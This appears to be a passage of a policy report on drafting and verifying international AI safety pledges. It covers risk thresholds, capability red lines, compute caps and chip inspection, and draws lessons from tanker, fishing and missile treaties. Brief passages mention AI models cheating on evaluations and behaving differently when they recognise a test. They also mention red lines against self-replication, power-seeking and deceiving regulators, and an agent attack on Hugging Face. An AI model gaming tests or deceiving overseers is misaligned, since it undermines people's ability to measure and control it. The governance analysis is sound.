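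They recommend that a regulator or company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a risk model to work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and set the capability thresholds accordingly. Otherwise, a threshold for hacking may permit far more expected harm than one for biological weapons, without anyone intending it. But they argue that risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision. Companies would also have a strong incentive to produce low estimates. An estimate above the limit could instead trigger further tests or a report to the regulator, which might then have the power to veto the release.

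A state that followed this advice would make a weaker promise than the specimen clause, because an estimate above the limit would start a procedure instead of proving a breach. Most governments probably couldn't responsibly offer more today. But Koessler and colleagues see regulators as the most legitimate bodies to choose the level, so a government that adopts the weaker form should still set the level itself.

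### A number that nobody can verify

A limit of 1 in 1,000 can be useful even if confirming it takes 3,000 years. A government that allows the release of a powerful model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it names one. If it names a limit and publishes the estimate behind its decision, other people can dispute a particular step in that estimate. The limit could still do harm, because a precise figure can make a guess look like a measurement.

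They can also test some of the steps. Suppose the panel estimates that a terrorist group with an AI model's help has a 10 per cent chance of completing a certain stage of the work. Another state's institute recruits ten comparable teams, gives them the same AI model and a harmless substitute for the pathogen, and five succeed. If the 10 per cent estimate were right, the probability of five or more successes would be about 1 in 600. The panel would have to raise its figure for that stage, perhaps to 50 per cent. If this path accounted for nearly all of an overall estimate of 1 in 2,000, the new estimate would be about 1 in 400, and the state would be in breach before anyone had been hurt.

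## Writing and checking a limit on capabilities or training compute

A panel's estimate of risk depends partly on what AI models can do, which testers can find out without waiting for a disaster. A state can therefore promise to limit models' capabilities instead of the risk they create. It can also promise to limit what people use models for, or how much computing power goes into training one.

If a state pledges to limit AI hacking capabilities, for example, it breaks its pledge as soon as a model in the country can break into a power company's network by itself, even if nobody asks it to. Under a limit on use, the breach occurs only when somebody uses a model for such an attack. A compute cap limits only the number of calculations used in training, so a model that exceeds the cap is a breach even if it is very bad at hacking.

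A limit on use is distinct from a capability limit. It is a process pledge if the state promises to outlaw the use and prosecute offenders, and a risk-level pledge if the state promises that the use will never happen. The risk-level pledge sets the level at zero, so a single case breaks it. Limits on use suit dangers that a government can avoid by its own decision, such as letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons. They are much weaker where one criminal can cause the harm, because the police will often learn of the use only afterwards.

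### Red lines

Campaigners use the term "red lines" for limits on both abilities and uses. Two non-profits, CeSIA and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations in September 2025. It calls for governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. By July 2026 it had more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. Of the three autumn 2026 texts sorted earlier, only the Trump–Xi understanding on military decisions comes close to a red line.

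The campaign does not endorse any particular limit, but it gives examples. Some would restrict how AI is used, such as bans on giving it the authority to launch nuclear weapons, on social scoring and on systems that pass themselves off as human. Others would restrict what systems can do, and these apply at different stages. One would ban the "uncontrolled release" of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, another would ban the deployment of systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction, and a third would ban the development of systems that cannot be shut down at once if people lose control of them. Only a ban on development applies inside the laboratory. A developer could comply with a ban on release or deployment and still have a dangerous agent in its own tests, which is where the attack on Hugging Face began.

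According to the campaign, the same six subjects came up independently at each of its workshops, including biological weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), which covers one of those workshops, groups the six under five headings and adds human rights and control of critical infrastructure. It also notes that not all participants agreed on its specific red lines. People who agree that AI should not help make biological weapons may still disagree about how much help a limit should allow.

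The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and other countries, have come closer to usable wording. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), signed in Beijing, sets five red lines. The first rules out any system that could copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The others concern seeking power, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks without human help, and deceiving designers or regulators about any of these. The line on power covers only what a system does, so a system that could seize power but has not tried to would comply. Several lines also depend on words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious", which a drafter would have to replace with numbers.

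Later meetings added little to the list. Aisafetychina's *Special Edition* reported that a 2025 statement from Shanghai again called for red lines. In April 2026 the scientists met in London and warned that within a year, people with minimal technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises the resulting statement, in which they asked states to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen safeguards on frontier models and improve evaluations. The summary mentions no new red lines.

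### Draft treaties with a compute cap

Proposals for compute caps contain specific numbers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them, and finds that four set thresholds. The four are *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues); *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues); and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023).

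The table gives their thresholds as Koopmanschap and Barten listed them in July 2026. Drafters use the H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, as a unit of computing capacity. The chip numbers for Miotti and Aguirre are conversions from operations per second.

| Draft | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training needs approval or monitoring above (FLOP) | Limit on one computer or cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24, or 10^23 for further training of an existing model | 10^22 | monitored above 16 H100s |
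| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | licence above about 100 H100s, ban above about 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | licence above about 1,000 H100s, ban above about 100,000 |

The strictest cap, proposed by Scher and colleagues, is a thousandth of the loosest. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Their cap would therefore forbid anyone from training such models again. They chose a low number because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities.

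The limit on clusters is meant to make illegal training too slow to be worthwhile. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only 73 days to reach 10^23 FLOP, the draft's limit for further training of an existing model. Enforcing the lower limit as strictly would require monitoring smaller clusters.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, but they cap compute instead because nobody can confidently predict, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. The first sign that a developer has breached a capability limit may therefore be a finished model that already has the forbidden ability. But an inspector can tell before a training run starts that it will exceed a compute cap.

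### What counts as being able

Whether a model exceeds a capability limit also depends on how testers score its results. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest task a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need for it. In June 2026 METR put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. A state that had promised that no model would exceed 24 hours would have kept its pledge under only one of these three scoring rules. METR had also called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the test can't measure a 24-hour limit well.

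The pledge should set a scoring rule for each forbidden ability, because a model may fool the scorer instead of doing the task. If the task is to write a large program, counting such an attempt as a success overstates the model's ability, but counting it as a failure may understate it, because the model might have been able to write the program without the trick. A limit on hacking, however, is meant to prevent unexpected tricks like this.

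The software around a model can matter just as much. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses interactive environments people can solve. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the information the model works from. A limit of 80 per cent would have been broken only if the pledge relied on the second score. The foundation considers the standard set-up fair for comparing models because every model gets the same help. A state that wants to limit danger should test with the strongest set-up available, because that is what an attacker will use.

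Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The 2026 International AI Safety Report says this problem is growing, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*.

A capability limit on hacking that settles these points could read:

> From 1 January 2028, no AI model on any computer in the country, released or unreleased, will be able to break into the test network in Annex A without human help. The national AI safety institute will give each model 20 attempts, with its safeguards off and the strongest tools the institute or the developer has. An attempt succeeds if the model copies the marked file from the network, by any method. One success shows the model is above the limit. The institute will replace the test network every six months, and any other signatory's institute may repeat a test.

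Even if a model fails all 20 attempts, the 95 per cent upper bound on its success rate is 14 per cent, so it might still get into the network about once in seven tries. More attempts would tighten this bound but cost more. Replacing the test network every six months makes it harder for developers to train models to fail on a familiar one, but results from different years are then not strictly comparable.

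Because a model can pass the limit during training, a state also needs a lower level at which its developers have to slow down. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes such early-warning thresholds. A model that passes a threshold could be close to a red line, and its developer would have to submit a safety case. For the specimen limit, a warning level could be a simpler network, and a developer could continue training only if its model failed to enter it. This rule is a process pledge, but without it the state would have little chance of keeping the capability limit.

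Checking another country's capability limit is harder still. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that the foreign testers have to be sure that they are examining the right model, that neither side can steal secrets during the test, and that the test measures what it should. A government could hand over a weak model and keep a stronger one in a secret data centre. To rule that out, the testers would need to know where the country's AI chips are and what they are being used for, the same information they would need to check a compute cap.

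### Counting chips and checking what they do

A compute cap is easier to check than a capability limit because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, a large building and a lot of electricity. Inspectors can check for these without deciding whether a model is dangerous. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into confirming that declared computing complies with the rules and confirming that there is no undeclared computing. In practice this takes four steps.

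1. **Find the chips.** New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Existing chips are harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, a research group, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Knowing the owner does not always reveal the building. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the chips.

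2. **Inspect the data centres.** Inspectors compare the chips in each building with the state's declaration and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start at once if governments granted access. Chips could eventually report their own locations by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, and current chips are probably not secure enough to prevent this.

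3. **Account for the computing time.** Each data centre keeps a record of what its chips did, and inspectors check whether enough unexplained time remains for an illegal training run. Suppose a centre has 10,000 H100s, which can provide 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. At half the chips' top speed, training a model with 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours. The centre would therefore have to account for about 94 per cent of its time. If ten such centres could share one secret training run, each would have to account for more than 99 per cent.

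4. **Ask people.** A secret project needs engineers, builders and electricians, any of whom might talk. A programme to protect and reward whistleblowers can expose a hidden building as well as a false record, and inspectors can interview staff separately to look for contradictions. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use but cannot say how effective they would be, since that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

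The third step is the least developed, because a record is useful only if inspectors can tell whether it is true.

| Check | What it can show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Physical counts and cameras | declared chips are present and stay in place | usable now, if states grant access |
| Satellite images | large data centres that a state has not declared | usable now for sites above about 10 megawatts |
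| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | hidden sites and false records | usable now, effectiveness unclear |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | the chips can answer users but cannot efficiently join a large training run | probably needs only small changes to existing equipment |
| Repeating part of a declared task | the record matches what the chips did | needs a data centre that both sides trust |
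| Devices that monitor network traffic or power use | undeclared work on known chips | needs further research and building |
| Security features inside the chips | a detailed log of what each chip did | some exist, but probably not secure against a state |

Most methods that Scher and Thiergart reviewed would need years of research before anyone could use them. In November 2024, they thought that one type of secure monitoring processor, which could be added to existing chips, might take less than two years to design and test. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still described the solutions for monitoring known chips as unfinished, but they consider such monitoring feasible because inspectors who have doubts about a building can have its power cut off. States that signed a cap today would have to rely mainly on inspectors, cameras and informants.

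The weak point in checking a compute limit is a data centre that inspectors do not know about. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is unusual on a building of its size. One open-source program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government trying to hide a data centre could probably defeat this kind of search at larger sizes too. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal.

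Baker and colleagues add that even a perfect check of the number of operations does not show whether the cap reduces the danger. That depends on what a model trained just below the cap can do, which changes every year.

### What a cap allows after three years

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer calculations. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a model trained at the cap after *t* years will perform like one that would have needed *r*^*t* times the cap at the start. If *r* is 3 and the cap is 10^25 FLOP, a model trained at the cap after three years will perform like one that originally needed 27 times as much, or 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. If *r* is 6, it will perform like one that needed 216 times as much.

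| Years after signing | 1.8 times a year | 3 times a year | 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 9 | 36 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 27 | 216 |
| 5 | 19 | 243 | 7,776 |

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 study of language models for the figure of 3. In that study, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. That range corresponds to efficiency gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, so assuming 6 is somewhat pessimistic. At 3 times a year, the thousandfold gap between the strictest and loosest draft treaties equals a little over six years of progress.

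Progress can also come in jumps. According to Ho and colleagues, the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals about two years of progress at the average rate. Another invention of that size could make a cap far too loose before the signatories can meet to revise it.

Developers can also improve a model after its main training by training it further on selected tasks, giving it tools, prompting it better or letting it work longer on each question. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues surveyed such methods and found that most improved test results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. The methods typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. If new methods added a further factor of five over the three years, the 27 in the table would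 become 135. This estimate is rough because the gains vary greatly between tasks.

Counting later training towards the cap solves part of this problem. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives later training its own, lower limit, but does not count prompting, which leaves the model unchanged. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed because of the software around the model, and changing that software would not have counted towards a training cap either. A state that adopts a cap should therefore keep testing models that comply with it.

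### Lowering the cap

A compute cap meant to limit abilities has to fall as training becomes more efficient. To allow only what 10^25 FLOP could achieve at the start, the cap would have to drop after three years to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP if efficiency triples each year, or to 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP if it grows sixfold each year.

The drafts differ on who could lower the limit. In *Keep the Future Human*, an international agency may reduce it to compensate for better algorithms. Under the treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of a technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the executive council approves it, and the council's first members, the United States and China, would each have a veto. If either vetoed a lower threshold, the old one would return and become less effective as algorithms improved.

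A drafter can reverse this by making the reduction automatic:

> In 2028, nobody in the country will train an AI model with more than 10^25 FLOP in total, including all later training of the same model. On 1 January of each following year, the cap will fall to one-third of its previous value. The signatories may set a different value for the coming year, but only by unanimous vote and after their technical panel has published its estimate of the past year's progress.

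The cap now keeps falling when the signatories disagree. If progress is slower than expected, the rule will forbid some harmless models until every signatory agrees to relax it. If progress is faster, the cap will still be too loose, so the signatories might also want an emergency power to lower it.

A lower cap is harder to verify because smaller sites can break it. The following table assumes that the chips run at half their top speed.

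| Hidden site | Visible cooling equipment | Time to exceed 10^25 FLOP | Time to exceed 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 23 days | 21 hours |
| 1,000 H100s | air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | 8 months | 9 days |
| 100 H100s | none that stands out, and the site fits in a 12-metre container | 6 years | 3 months |

When the agreement begins, 100 chips hidden in a container pose little threat because they would need six years to exceed the cap. Three years later, the same chips could exceed the lowered cap in three months, and the container would be almost impossible to find from the air. If the signatories don't lower the cap, it stays as easy to verify but allows much more capable models. They can delay this problem by finding as many existing chips as possible at the start and tracking every new one, so that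 few are left for a hidden site.

Scher and colleagues would also try to slow algorithmic progress. Their treaty bans research that advances general AI capabilities and allows monitored training runs to use only methods on an approved list. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, which would make the ban easier to check through interviews and whistleblowers. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Many governments that could accept a cap on very large training runs would probably refuse to forbid scientists to study more efficient ones. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much such a ban would slow the fall in the compute needed for a given capability, so a drafter cannot yet say how many more years it would keep a cap effective.

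## Which rules were obeyed in treaties that tried more than one form

No AI agreement has been in force long enough to show whether states would obey a cap on computing more readily than a limit on what models can do. Shipping, fishing and nuclear arms control have longer records. In each, governments tried to reduce the same harm by restricting both the means and the result.

### Two rules for the same tankers

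Until the 1950s, oil tankers that had delivered their cargo filled some of their tanks with seawater as ballast and washed out the others. Before reaching port, captains pumped the dirty water overboard, along with the oil that had stuck to the tank walls, about 0.4 per cent of the cargo. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts this at 400 tons of oil per voyage for an average tanker. The whole fleet discharged a million tons or more a year, about twice as much as accidents spilled.

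The first treaty, signed in 1954, banned such discharges within 50 miles of the coast but allowed them in most of the ocean. Only the flag state, where the ship was registered, could decide whether to prosecute. Flag states were generally reluctant to prosecute, according to Szepes in *MARPOL 73/78*. Dempsey's *Compliance and Enforcement in International Law* (1984) partly blames flags of convenience, which let owners register ships in countries with which they have little connection.

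MARPOL, the treaty that replaced it, took effect in October 1983 with two sets of rules for tankers, one of which limits discharges. Near coasts and in specially protected areas, discharged water must leave no visible trace of oil. Elsewhere, a tanker may release at most 60 litres of oil per mile, and no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity on any one ballast voyage. The average tanker carried about 100,000 tons, so its limit per voyage was less than 7 tons, instead of 400.

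The other set of rules requires equipment. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater, so the ballast never touches oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with oil instead of water, which leaves much less oily water to dispose of. Large tankers built before 1980 need one of the two, those built between 1980 and 1982 need segregated tanks, and newer ones need both.

*Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) compares the two sets of rules in what comes close to a natural experiment. Both applied to the same countries over the same period, and ship operators had strong economic reasons to break both. Differences in national wealth or in concern for the sea therefore cannot easily explain why one was obeyed more. The equipment rule produced "dramatically higher levels of compliance". By 1991, 94 per cent of large tankers built before 1980 had at least one of the two technologies, and 98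 per cent of newer ones had the equipment required for their age.

Compliance with the discharge limits is much harder to measure, because nobody watched most voyages. Oil industry surveys from the 1970s, when governments were introducing the limit of 1/15,000 under the older treaty, give a rough idea. Oil companies' own tankers discharged about three times the limit on average, and independently owned tankers about thirty times. For a ship of average size, thirty times the limit is about 200 tons, or half the oil that stuck to the tank walls.

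Owners might have installed crude oil washing without a treaty, because it lets them deliver more of the oil they carry. They had no such reason to install segregated tanks, which cost about $5 million per ship and brought them no economic benefit. American pressure could better explain why owners obeyed the equipment rule. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell 1993) describes how leadership passed from Britain to the United States, which cared more about pollution and had far more influence over other countries. But the United States could have used that influence to enforce the discharge limits too. It probably achieved more with the equipment rule because its inspectors could board a tanker in an American port but could not follow it across the Atlantic.

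### Why owners installed the tanks

The table compares the two sets of rules, using the details in Mitchell's case study.

| | Discharge limits | Equipment rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who can detect a breach | air and naval patrols, or inspectors in oil-exporting countries | the shipyard, and inspectors in any port |
| Who can act on it | depending on the limit, the state that detects it or the flag state | any state that detects it, which can also detain the ship |
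| When an owner or captain can cheat | on every ballast voyage | when the ship is built or refitted |
| Effect on running costs | careful operation could save $17,000 per voyage | segregated tanks added $1,500 per voyage |

Surprisingly, the last row shows that tanker operators broke the rule that could have saved money and obeyed the one that cost money. This is probably because the savings went to whoever owned the oil. Oil companies strongly supported the limit on total discharges because it forced independent tanker owners, who carried other people's cargo, to recover oil they would otherwise have dumped.

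In theory, the total limit was also easy to enforce, because a tanker that arrived to load with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its washings at sea. But the inspectors who could check the tanks worked in oil-exporting countries. Those countries probably had little reason to act, because much of the oil washed up on other countries' beaches and delaying a tanker would delay their own exports.

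To evade the equipment rule, an owner ordering a new tanker would have needed a shipyard to leave out the required tanks, a classification society (a private body that certifies ships) to approve the result, and an insurer to cover it. Any of them could refuse before the ship carried any oil. Mitchell concludes that the equipment rule succeeded partly because it prevented violations instead of just deterring them. It also made violations visible, carried credible penalties and cost governments little, since it relied on existing inspections. A companion article, Mitchell (1994), adds that successful rules used differences between states. A country that wanted to protect its beaches could detain a ship itself instead of waiting for an indifferent flag state to act.

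Segregated tanks are more reliable than equipment that a crew has to operate, because the ship's layout keeps oil and ballast apart whatever the crew does. Ships must also carry separators that remove oil from engine-room waste water, and some crews bypass them with an improvised connection called a "magic pipe". In 2016 Princess Cruise Lines agreed to pay $40 million after engineers on one of its ships did this. A newly hired engineer had reported it to the authorities. An inspector checking only whether the ship had a separator would have found one.

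### The case for the cheaper rule

Most shipping states opposed the equipment rule. They argued that the discharge limits could protect the sea just as well for less money, and Mitchell's figures support the claim about cost. Segregated tanks left an owner $18,500 worse off per voyage than careful operation did, in addition to the $5 million for the tanks. The shipping states accepted the rule largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have been even more expensive.

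Their argument assumes that tankers would obey both rules equally well. Suppose a tanker with the required equipment releases 10 tons per voyage, one that obeys the discharge limit releases 7, and one that ignores whichever rule applies releases 400. If 98 per cent of tankers comply with the equipment rule, the average release is about 18 tons. The discharge limit would need about 97 per cent compliance to match that. If half the tankers obeyed it, the average would be more than 200 tons.

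The objection is stronger where monitoring is better. *Domestic Compliance with International Environmental Agreements* (Roginko 1994) reviews research which found that technology requirements are simpler to enforce but rule out cheaper substitutes. Performance standards let firms find those substitutes, but governments can enforce the standards only if they can reliably measure performance. The shipping states might well have been right if every tanker had carried a tamper-proof meter on its discharge pipe.

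Szepes cites estimates that ships released about 2 million tons of oil a year in the late 1980s and 450,000 tons in 2007, and credits MARPOL with the decline. The compliance figures for tankers do not show how much of the decline came from the equipment rule.

### Fishing days and catch quotas

To protect a fish stock, a government can limit fishing effort (the number of boats, their engine size or their days at sea) or set a quota on the tonnes they catch. Fisheries managers call effort limits "input controls", but like compute caps, they are not input pledges.

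Boats are about as easy to inspect as tankers, and an inspector can check days at sea against harbour records or a tracking device. But a boat can keep to its permitted days and still catch more fish each day. When satellite navigation reached Australia's northern prawn fishery, researchers compared boats with and without it. A receiver alone raised a boat's fishing power by 4 per cent, and a receiver with an electronic plotter raised it by 7 per cent, or 12 per cent after three years of practice with both.

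Across many fisheries, most estimates of the gain in fishing power from better technology are between 2 and 4 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, a fleet that never adds a boat or a day at sea doubles its fishing power in about 23 years. To keep the fleet's real effort constant, managers would have to cut its days at sea by about 3 per cent every year, and fishers would see each cut as a new loss.

A catch quota avoids this problem, because a boat with better gear fills the quota sooner. But if the whole fleet shares one quota, every crew has a reason to race. A commission of the United States and Canada sets the catch limits for Alaskan halibut. By the early 1990s, the season in the main areas had shrunk to a few one-day openings a year. In 1995 the United States divided its quota among individual boat owners, and the season then lasted about eight months.

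Crews cheat on catch quotas at sea, as they do on discharge limits. A crew can throw back dead low-value fish to save its quota for better ones, or falsify its records. In the worst known case, Soviet whaling fleets reported killing about 2,700 humpback whales in the Southern Hemisphere between the late 1940s and early 1970s, but killed more than 48,000. Other governments could not see the real records until the 1990s. The illegal catches largely ended after the whaling nations agreed in 1972 to put foreign observers on one another's ships.

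Fish stocks can also shrink when fishers obey a quota, if the quota is too high. Canadian scientists overestimated the northern cod stock in the 1980s, partly because they relied on the fishing fleet's catch rates. Those rates stayed high while the stock shrank, because boats had better equipment and the remaining fish gathered where crews could find them. Canada closed the fishery in 1992. Better gear can therefore also undermine a catch quota by misleading the people who set it.

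### Missile launchers and warheads

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a five-year Interim Agreement on strategic missiles. It froze the number of fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles and capped submarine launchers at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. A launcher is a silo in the ground or a tube in a submarine. The two governments counted launchers because their satellites could see silos and submarines under construction, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

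Both sides broadly kept to the numerical limits, which was easier for the United States because it had no plans for more silos. Roginko warns that states may comply with a rule simply because it codifies what they already do. The freeze constrained the Soviet Union more, because it had been adding silos quickly.

The agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. By 1975 the United States had put 550 Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, into silos that had held single-warhead missiles. This raised the number of warheads in those silos from 550 to 1,650 without adding launchers. Thirty-one submarines received 496 Poseidon missiles with about ten warheads each, or nearly 5,000 in all. The Soviet Union began to deploy its own multiple-warhead missiles in the mid-1970s. The agreement did not cause this growth, since the United States had begun deploying such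 missiles before 1972, but it allowed both countries to continue.

The agreement barred both sides from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the two governments never agreed on what counted as heavy. This allowed the Soviet Union to replace many of its light missiles with the much larger SS-19.

Later negotiators changed what they counted. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the United States never ratified, would have counted every missile of a type tested with multiple warheads as a multiple-warhead missile, whatever it carried. The START treaty of 1991 limited warheads as well as launchers. It assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors could open selected missiles to check that they carried no more. The United States and the Soviet Union could limit warheads directly only because they had agreed to let in inspectors.

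### When a rule on means works

The tanker rule worked better than the limits on fishing boats and missile silos because an owner who has installed segregated tanks has no cheap way to put oil in the ballast water, and would gain little by doing so. Fishers who cannot buy a second boat can still buy better sonar, and a general who cannot build another silo can order a missile with more warheads. Visibility alone does not explain the difference, since tankers, fishing boats and silos are all large, durable and fairly easy to count, and states could enforce limits on all of them.

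The tanker rule was also based on engineers' knowledge of how the oil got into the water, and the equipment it required blocked that path. A limit on boats or launchers restricts only one input to the harm, and people can use more of the others.

Before choosing such a rule, a drafter should ask what a clever opponent would do after obeying it to the letter, and how difficult that would be. If it would be easy, the drafter needs to limit the result or add a rule that tightens automatically. A limit on the result works best if everything has to pass a point where someone can measure it, such as a port where boats land their fish, or if inspectors can check on site.

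The equipment rule does not fit one form exactly, so these cases do not show whether process pledges generally do better or worse than outcome pledges. Governments own few tankers, so each had to make private owners install the equipment. A state's promise to require the equipment, inspect ships and detain those without it is a process pledge. If the state instead promises that every tanker under its flag will have the equipment, that is an outcome pledge of a kind, because a single ship without it would show a breach, though the pledge limits neither risk nor what a ship can do. The discharge limit is also hard to classify, since it restricts a captain's actions but measures them by the oil released. A drafter can learn more from the tanker study about what to regulate than about which of the three forms to choose.

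### Data centres and algorithms

Large data centres, like tankers, are expensive and conspicuous, and they depend on a few suppliers who could refuse to deliver. A chipmaker could withhold chips as a shipyard could withhold a ship, and a grid operator could refuse to connect a building without a certificate. Roginko notes that leading states can more easily control companies based elsewhere when an industry is concentrated and international, as tanker shipping is. The supply of AI chips is probably even more concentrated.

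An equipment rule for AI might require every new data centre above 10 megawatts to install devices that limit the flow of data between groups of chips, which would make large training runs inefficient. Older data centres could choose from simpler measures, as older tankers did. Ideally the operator would be unable to bypass the device, as with a segregated ballast tank. Most safeguards on AI models are more like oily-water separators, because they are software that the developer can switch off. A rule that merely required developers to install them would invite the kind of evasion seen on ships, where crews have used "magic pipes" to bypass the separator.

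Unlike a ship, however, a data centre never has to enter a foreign port, so other states can inspect it only if the host country lets them in. They could refuse to sell the host country chips or keep its models off their markets. But a finished model carries no reliable record of where its developer trained it, and a secret military project needs no foreign customers. Blocking large training runs would also not affect models that already exist, including those behind the attack on Hugging Face.

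Unlike a tanker, a better way to train a model can fit in a short paper or in one engineer's head, and copying it takes almost no effort. Algorithms are more like fishing technology in that respect, but they improve far faster. If training efficiency triples every year, it doubles in less than eight months, compared with 23 years for the fishing fleet. At that rate, a fixed compute cap would lose its effect much sooner than a fixed limit on fishing days.

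The counting rules in the missile treaties suggest a partial remedy. Inspectors could treat every cluster of chips as if its owner were using it at full speed for training, just as negotiators assumed each missile carried as many warheads as it could. That would remove the need to prove what the chips were doing at each moment. A missile type had a known maximum, which the other side could often observe in flight tests, but nobody knows the best model someone could train on 10,000 chips. A developer who finds a better training method also has good reasons to keep it secret.

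Limits on how people use AI face the same problem as discharge limits, because every request to a model is another chance to break them. Monitoring could be easier than it was at sea if the model runs on a company's servers, since the company can log each request and a government can require an audit. Once anyone can download a model and run it on a private computer, the state is about as unlikely to see a violation as it was to catch a tanker discharging at night in mid-ocean.

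## Comparing pledges made by different states

States' AI safety pledges are much harder to compare than the equipment requirements for tankers, which were the same for any two ships of the same size and age, whatever flag they flew. The pledges differ in form, and the states differ enormously in size. It helps to assess separately whether each state did what it said it would do and whether it did its share.

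The three states in the table are invented.

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 25,000 billion | 3,000 billion | 500 billion |
| AI research | 100 billion | 4 billion | 0.1 billion |
| Safety budget | 100 million | 80 million | 20 million |
| Safety budget as a share of GDP | 0.0004% | 0.0027% | 0.0040% |
| Safety budget as a share of AI research | 0.1% | 2% | 20% |
| Frontier models | 10 | 1 | 0 |
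| Frontier models tested | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Testing rate | 60% | 100% | undefined |

Suppose state A promised to spend 90 million and test half its models, and did both. State C promised only to spend 25 million and broke that promise, but it spends ten times as large a share of its GDP on safety as A does. A government can always do well on a measure of kept promises by promising little.

Climate negotiators have faced the same problem because countries also choose their own climate pledges. Aldy, Pizer and Akimoto (2017) offer a template for comparing countries' efforts, in advance and in retrospect, in *Comparing Emissions Mitigation Efforts Across Countries*. They expect people to ask whether similar countries are making comparable efforts.

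A leads in cash, but C leads in safety spending as a share of both GDP and AI research. Both shares give the same ranking, but A is much further behind on the second. A would have to spend 1 billion on safety to match C's share of GDP and 20 billion to match its share of AI research. C's 20 per cent share of AI research is so high mainly because C does very little AI research.

The testing rate is undefined for C, which has no frontier models. Giving C 0 or 100 per cent in a league table would penalise or reward it for having nothing to test. A's rate of 60 per cent also leaves out the most important figure, the four frontier models that went untested.

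### What makes the figures comparable

Comparing input figures requires a shared definition of safety spending and a shared price basis. Suppose a specialist costs 200,000 a year in A and 80,000 in C. A's 100 million would then pay for 500 specialists and C's 20 million for 250, so C could employ half as many people with a fifth of the budget. But chips cost roughly the same everywhere. Comparisons should therefore adjust salaries for local prices and convert spending on chips at the market exchange rate.

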